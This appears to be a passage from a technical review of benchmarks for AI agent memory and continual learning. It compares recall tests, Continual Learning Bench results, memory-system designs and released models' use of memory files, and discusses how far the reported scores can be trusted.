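Models still misread records even after a perfect search. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o exactly the right sessions, its accuracy varied by up to 10 points depending on how the sessions were presented. The model did best when the sessions were in a structured format and it took notes on each before answering. In EMemBench, Li and colleagues saw agents undercount items in long lists and treat an attempt to chop wood as wood collected. Sometimes an agent worked out the right value and then gave a different one. Liang and colleagues examined 400 failures in their simulated homes and traced 61.3% to the model acting on a belief that its own history contradicted.

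Which cause matters most depends on the design of the store. In MemMachine, retrieving more text added 4.2 points, and better formatting and search prompts added about 2 points each, while changing how the system splits text for storage added only 0.8. But MemMachine keeps whole conversations, so it loses little information in storage. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test on building plans, gives credit for memory only when the retrieved text is relevant, covers the key facts and appears in the answer. The systems tested lost a great deal of quality in writing and accessing memories, compared with a model that read the earlier messages directly.

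Even a comparison with perfect evidence can mislead. *RECON* (2026) uses a written case file of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens in its ordinary condition and replaces it in the ideal condition with the structured list of events from which the file was generated. The gap between the two therefore reflects the difficulty of understanding a narrative as well as the difficulty of finding information in it.

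### How far to trust the scores

Many of these histories now fit in one context window. A LoCoMo conversation takes up less than 2% of a million-token window, and the shorter LongMemEval history about 12%. A high score on these histories shows that a system can find the right text efficiently, but not that it needs long-term memory to do so. The versions with 1.5 million and 10 million tokens are better tests of long-term memory, but far fewer developers publish results on them.

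The leading scores are also too close to rank. MemMachine and MemStrata differ by 12 of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, that would affect 15 questions, and the judge model also makes mistakes. EMemBench avoids this problem by computing its answers from the game, but this works only when the program has access to the full state of the world.

Many of the highest scores come from developers of memory products. MemVerge tuned MemMachine on the same benchmark it reports. One sign of this is that GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5 by 2.6 points after prompt optimisation. MemStrata's 95% is based on "source-aware" grading, while its comparison of short and long histories uses reference-only grading.

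MemStrata discloses more of its limits than most papers do. On a sample of questions about the 1.5-million-token histories, the system got 9 right that a simpler embedding search got wrong, and the reverse happened 6 times. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 61% of the time, so the extra machinery showed no clear benefit. The paper also reports that earlier versions of the system had used the rest of BEAM's million-token questions during development.

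How a benchmark treats unanswerable questions can change its ranking of systems. In EMemBench's text games, adding Mem0 to GPT-5.1 raised its score on unanswerable questions from 46.9% to 92.1%, but lowered its score on questions about single facts from 76.7% to 43.4%. That system would do better on a test with many unanswerable questions than on the usual version of LoCoMo, which has none and would therefore favour a system that always guesses.

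None of these benchmarks measures damage to a model's weights. A developer could train a model on every conversation and get a high recall score while the model's mathematics or safety behaviour deteriorated. Good recall also doesn't guarantee better work later, which tests such as Continual Learning Bench try to measure.

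## Tests of agents that learn from experience, and observations of released models

An agent can remember an event without learning anything from it. Suppose an agent looks up a camera in a shop's database, finds the price 19999, and tells the user that the camera costs $19,999. The user replies that this is wrong. A week later the agent can repeat the whole exchange, so it would do well on a recall test, but it still says that a tripod listed at 4999 costs $4,999. To avoid the second mistake, it needed to infer from the first that the database stores prices in cents.

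*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* grades tests by how strong a claim they support. A test with a fixed history shows only that a system can remember and use what it was given. A test during which the system writes its own records shows that its store accumulates something. A test comes close to measuring continual learning only when feedback on earlier tasks improves performance on later tasks relative to suitable controls. Feedback from outside, such as a user's correction, is better evidence than an agent's own reflections, which it may store and later retrieve as if they were facts.

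### Six tasks with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) is a direct test of this kind. It has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems called instances. The instances of a task share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through them.

| Task | Instances | What there is to discover | What changes partway |
|---|---|---|---|
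| Mapping a radio band | 90 scans | Which transmitters use the band, including silent ones | Narrower channels appear |
| Fixing bugs in two code libraries | 19 issues | Where the relevant code and tests are | The second library replaces the first |
| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival | Each of five studies has its own variables and biases |
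| Querying a product database | 40 questions | Table names, units and formats | The database migrates after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | How each type of opponent bets | The opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates and effects of price | The visible store rotates, and irrelevant columns change |

In the database task, an agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The migration adds a new price column for electronics and leaves the old one in place, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier gets an outdated price and no error message.

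Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help. The hidden structure also had to be something a model could not have already learned. The code task is the least certain to meet this requirement, because both libraries are public and may have been in a model's training data.

### Measuring gain

Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. One run keeps its history from instance to instance, and the other starts afresh each time. The gain is the difference in reward. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide it by the room for improvement:

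normalised gain = (r̄_with − r̄_without) / (r_max − r̄_without)

Here r̄_with and r̄_without are the average rewards with and without history, and r_max is the highest average reward possible. On a task where the maximum is 1, a hypothetical system that averages 0.2 without history and 0.4 with it has a normalised gain of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. A system that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 also gains 25% (0.1/0.4), because it had only 0.4 left to gain. If history instead lowered that system's average from 0.6 to 0.5, the gain would be −25%.

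A system can therefore have a high gain and still be bad at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a positive gain in the survival task, but its estimates were still worse overall than using the study's average for every group of patients. Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward, which compares every system with the same reference, GPT-5.4 without history.

### Plain history against memory systems

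The simplest systems kept the whole history in the context window. Others gave the model a notepad to maintain, or used Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and updates it after each instance. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that condense their history as it grows. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, with somewhat different figures. (Snorkel AI helped build the benchmark.)

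| Model | Memory | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain history | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 19.5% | $50 |
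| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain history | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 15.5% | $8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | 8.1% | $13 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 3.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. It beat ACE and, with two of the three models tested, the notepad. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain history in the paper and scored higher on the leaderboard, and the error bars are too wide to separate the two. Mem0 is the only one of these systems built mainly around retrieval, so the benchmark is not good evidence that retrieval is worse than keeping the full history in context.

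Equal averages can also hide large differences between tasks. Applying the formula to the totals for each task gives these gains:

| Task | Sonnet 4.6, plain history | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, plain history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 71% | 75% | 57% | 42% |
| Product database | 25% | 11% | 24% | 36% |
| Radio band | 24% | 23% | 38% | 20% |
| Code libraries | 23% | 8% | 7% | 27% |
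| Survival estimates | 7% | 16% | −2% | −3% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | −4% | −2% |

Mem0 did better on tasks where a few facts about a database or a library were enough to save steps. Plain history did better at forecasting sales and at the radio task, which requires a complete list of transmitters.

Gains were generally largest in tasks where an agent could benefit just by keeping a record. In the sales task, the shop discards each year's figures, so an agent that saves them has more data the next year. In the radio task, much of the work is remembering transmitters that have gone quiet. Most systems gained little or got worse at poker and the survival task, which depend more on inferring a pattern from many cases. The survival task also gives no feedback on the estimates. The notepad reduced Sonnet's winnings over 120 hands of poker from 317 big blinds to 115 (a big blind is the game's larger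 forced bet).

The error bars understate the uncertainty. Asawa and colleagues averaged most systems over five runs with history but ran each only once without it, and their calculations treat that single result as exact. In the survival task, GPT-5.4's total without history ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 depending on the software around it. The notepad system had the highest of these totals, and its apparent loss on this task lowered its average gain by about 8 points. Some of that loss may reflect a lucky run without history.

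The more capable model did not always learn more. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6 with the same plain history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

### How the agents failed

Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts. Each task has stages, such as the questions before and after the database migration. Gain on the first instance of a stage counts as stability, because the system has only older experience to draw on. Gain on the remaining instances counts as plasticity. If f is the fraction of instances that open a stage, then

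stability = f × (average gain on those instances) / (r_max − r̄_without)

Plasticity is calculated in the same way as stability, but for the other instances, and the two add up to the normalised gain. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stable learning. Plain history and Claude Code were the most plastic, and ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain history showed almost no stability.

However, a low stability score is weak evidence of forgetting. In the database task, only two of the 40 questions open a stage, and the agent has no experience before the first. Even the largest possible gain on question 21 would give a stability score of only about 2.5% (1/40). The score also measures how well old experience transfers to new conditions, whereas stability usually means maintaining performance on old ones. The poker task brings back two earlier opponents, but only the first hand after each return counts towards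 stability.

In the transcripts, agents doing the database task often kept early wrong beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were incorrect. An agent forecasting furniture sales had the opposite problem and let the latest result outweigh everything it knew about long-run demand. It decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. The next year it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. Trusting the store more would help the forecasting agent but make the database agents worse.

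In a third case, the agent didn't use information it had, so preserving the earlier studies better would not have helped. By the fifteenth survival dataset, it had seen several of the relevant variables in earlier studies, but it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups came from "a different study schema" and gave them all the same three survival probabilities. Its reward was 0.005, almost the same as it would have earned by reporting the study's average.

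Snorkel AI quotes Asawa as saying that memory systems did poorly because their designers probably had no clear measure to optimise. Before benchmarks like this one, they could easily measure recall but had few ways to measure improvement.

### What the results leave open

Four of the six tasks have between 12 and 40 instances, and the longest has 120. Plain history has an advantage in tests this short because most or all of it fits in the context window. An assistant that works for a year will produce far more text than these tests do, so the results are weak evidence about which kind of memory would work best for it.

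Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the model's weights. Their results therefore don't show whether self-distillation or sparse updates would produce a larger gain from the same experience, or how such training would affect the model's other abilities. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison, though Snorkel AI says it is working on one for some of the tasks.

This leaderboard also has no model newer than Opus 4.7, from April 2026, although Snorkel AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Results from October suggest that continual learning is still a key challenge for current agent software. They come from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), in which agents must pass each level of a ladder of office tasks to unlock the next.

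### Controlling what there is to reuse

If an agent gains nothing from experience, its memory may be poor, or the earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities with two kinds of task sequence. Later tasks in a compositional stream are designed to reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while a naive stream has no guarantee that earlier work will be useful. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning.

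The memory designs differed little on the naive streams, but on the compositional streams they differed more clearly in how well they took in new experience. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes hurt performance. Weak results on other benchmarks with loosely related tasks may therefore reflect the series of tasks more than the memory.

A third-party listing of Shu and colleagues' scores shows 66.7% accuracy on a compositional stream of coding problems and 44.5% on a naive one. This difference can't be treated as a gain, because the two streams may differ in difficulty and the listing has no scores without memory. On held-out coding problems, accuracy was 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one, so practice on tasks designed for reuse seems to have given little extra help with new problems.

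*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* (2026) introduces AgentMemoryBench, which mixes two kinds of experience that most tests keep apart. These are system memory, about how to do tasks, and personal memory, about the user. An agent booking a trip, for instance, might need to remember both how a website's calendar works and that the user hates early flights. The benchmark covers tool use, simulated physical tasks, websites and long conversations, and can interleave them. Its five modes measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the handling of conflicting knowledge.

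| | Continual Learning Bench | AgentCL | AgentMemoryBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of useful experience | Hidden structure shared by all instances | Earlier work that later tasks deliberately reuse | Mixed tasks and facts about the user |
| Main comparison | The same system with and without history | Streams with and without guaranteed reuse | Five modes of testing |
| Finding about memory | Elaborate systems often do no better than plain history | Gains are often small outside the compositional streams | Designs with a single memory have limits when the work is mixed |

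All three found weaknesses in existing designs, but they suggest different remedies. The results of Continual Learning Bench favour simple designs, while AgentMemoryBench comes with a more elaborate system that keeps system and personal memories in separate stores and uses a small router to choose which to consult. They could both be right. A router adds little when every instance belongs to one task, because most of the history is relevant. It may help more when an agent switches between a website and a user's travel plans, since much of the history is then irrelevant at any moment. However, the router's designers also built the test, so outsiders need to try the router on other tests.

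*ContinualSkillBench*, from August 2026, has longer sequences, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but the size of the improvement varied widely between models and fields.

A comparison between memory and no memory also needs a control for the extra text that memories add. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a fixed set of verified past experiences and tested them on real software repositories. Four of the five models solved more tasks with these memories than without them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the same number. The three models tested with irrelevant memories scored 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memories, so the improvement came from the content of the relevant memories.

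In the same experiment, all four existing memory systems tested made the model GLM-5 finish with far fewer steps and less text, but only one helped it solve more tasks. In its code and database tasks, Continual Learning Bench gives no credit for failure and more credit for solving a task in fewer steps. A higher score on those tasks could therefore come from solving more problems or just from solving the same ones faster.

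### Memory files in released models

A released model can use ordinary text files as external memory. The software around the model gives it a folder that persists between sessions, and commands to list, read and edit the files in it. The next session starts with an empty context window, and the model opens whichever files seem relevant. The weights stay frozen, and the model has to decide what to write, when to read the files and which of their contents to trust.

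After the mistake about the camera, a model could write down what happened: "3 May: gave the price as $19,999, user said this was wrong." Or it could write a rule: "Electronics prices are in cents. Checked against three products." The first note is close to episodic memory as Pink and colleagues define it. The second is written semantic memory, and is more useful when someone asks about the tripod. The rule is also more dangerous if wrong, because nothing in the note would reveal the mistake.

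Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer compared three Claude models on a series of questions, each in a separate session. BestHub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* identifies the series as the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Sonnet 4.6 wrote down failures and guesses but rarely reread them. Opus 4.7 built a reference document and marked what it was unsure of, but verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. In its best runs, Fable 5 investigated its failures, verified the explanation, and turned it into a rule that it consulted later. It verified up to 73% of its answers.

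These figures measure how carefully the models kept their notes, not how much the notes helped, and Fable 5's figures come from its best runs. But Snorkel AI reports that Fable also outperformed systems based on Opus and Sonnet on the benchmark. It attributes this to Anthropic training the model to extract general rules and manage its own memory. If so, the skill of using a memory store is learned parametrically, when the developer trains the model's weights before release.

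This would also explain why a memory system can suit one model but not another. *SCLATE* (2026), which provides software for testing agents over simulated days and weeks, found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory and surrounding software. It recommends evaluating the model, memory and surrounding software together.

### Slay the Spire

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported an experiment with Slay the Spire, a deck-building game in which the player starts over after each defeat. Access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times as often.

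Like the gain measure, this design compares each model with itself, with and without memory, which removes the advantage that a better player would have anyway. The final-act result lacks this control, so Fable 5 may have reached the final act more often because it plays better, regardless of its notes.

Anthropic did not report scores, the number of runs or error bars for the experiment, so the ratio of the two gains is hard to interpret. If memory raised Opus from 20 points to 30 and Fable from 20 to 50, Fable's gain would be three times as large, and the difference would matter. The ratio would be the same if Opus rose from 40 to 42 and Fable from 50 to 56. But if each of those smaller gains were uncertain by 2 points, both true gains could be 4, or Opus's could be zero, which would make the ratio undefined.

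This comparison is evidence that the same kind of store can help a newer model more, which agrees with the engineer's test. It doesn't establish how large the benefit is or whether it extends beyond this one game, which Anthropic chose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model leaves the game out of its summary of capability results but includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Fable 5's best run ended with $5,680, slightly less than Opus 4.8's $5,787. Vending-Bench uses its own system for managing context and includes no comparison without that system, so this result doesn't contradict the one from the game, but it shows that Fable 5 is not better at every long task.

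Other laboratories' models have been tested differently. Memory also accounts for the jump in GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that memory was used only within a single task. *VibeMemBench* tested memory carried over to new tasks, and its testers were not comparing their own company's models. Its mixed results are probably a better guide to what memory currently adds than a favourable result on one game.

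Repeating Anthropic's experiment on other kinds of task is harder for outsiders because Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on one set of professional tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% where Fable 5 answered and 17.6% where the safeguards diverted the request. A card game would be a good first test because it should rarely trigger the safeguards. Testers could also swap the files so that Opus 4.8 plays using the notes Fable 5 wrote. If Opus then improved as much as Fable did, Fable's advantage would come from writing better notes. If it didn't, more of the advantage would come from how Fable uses them.
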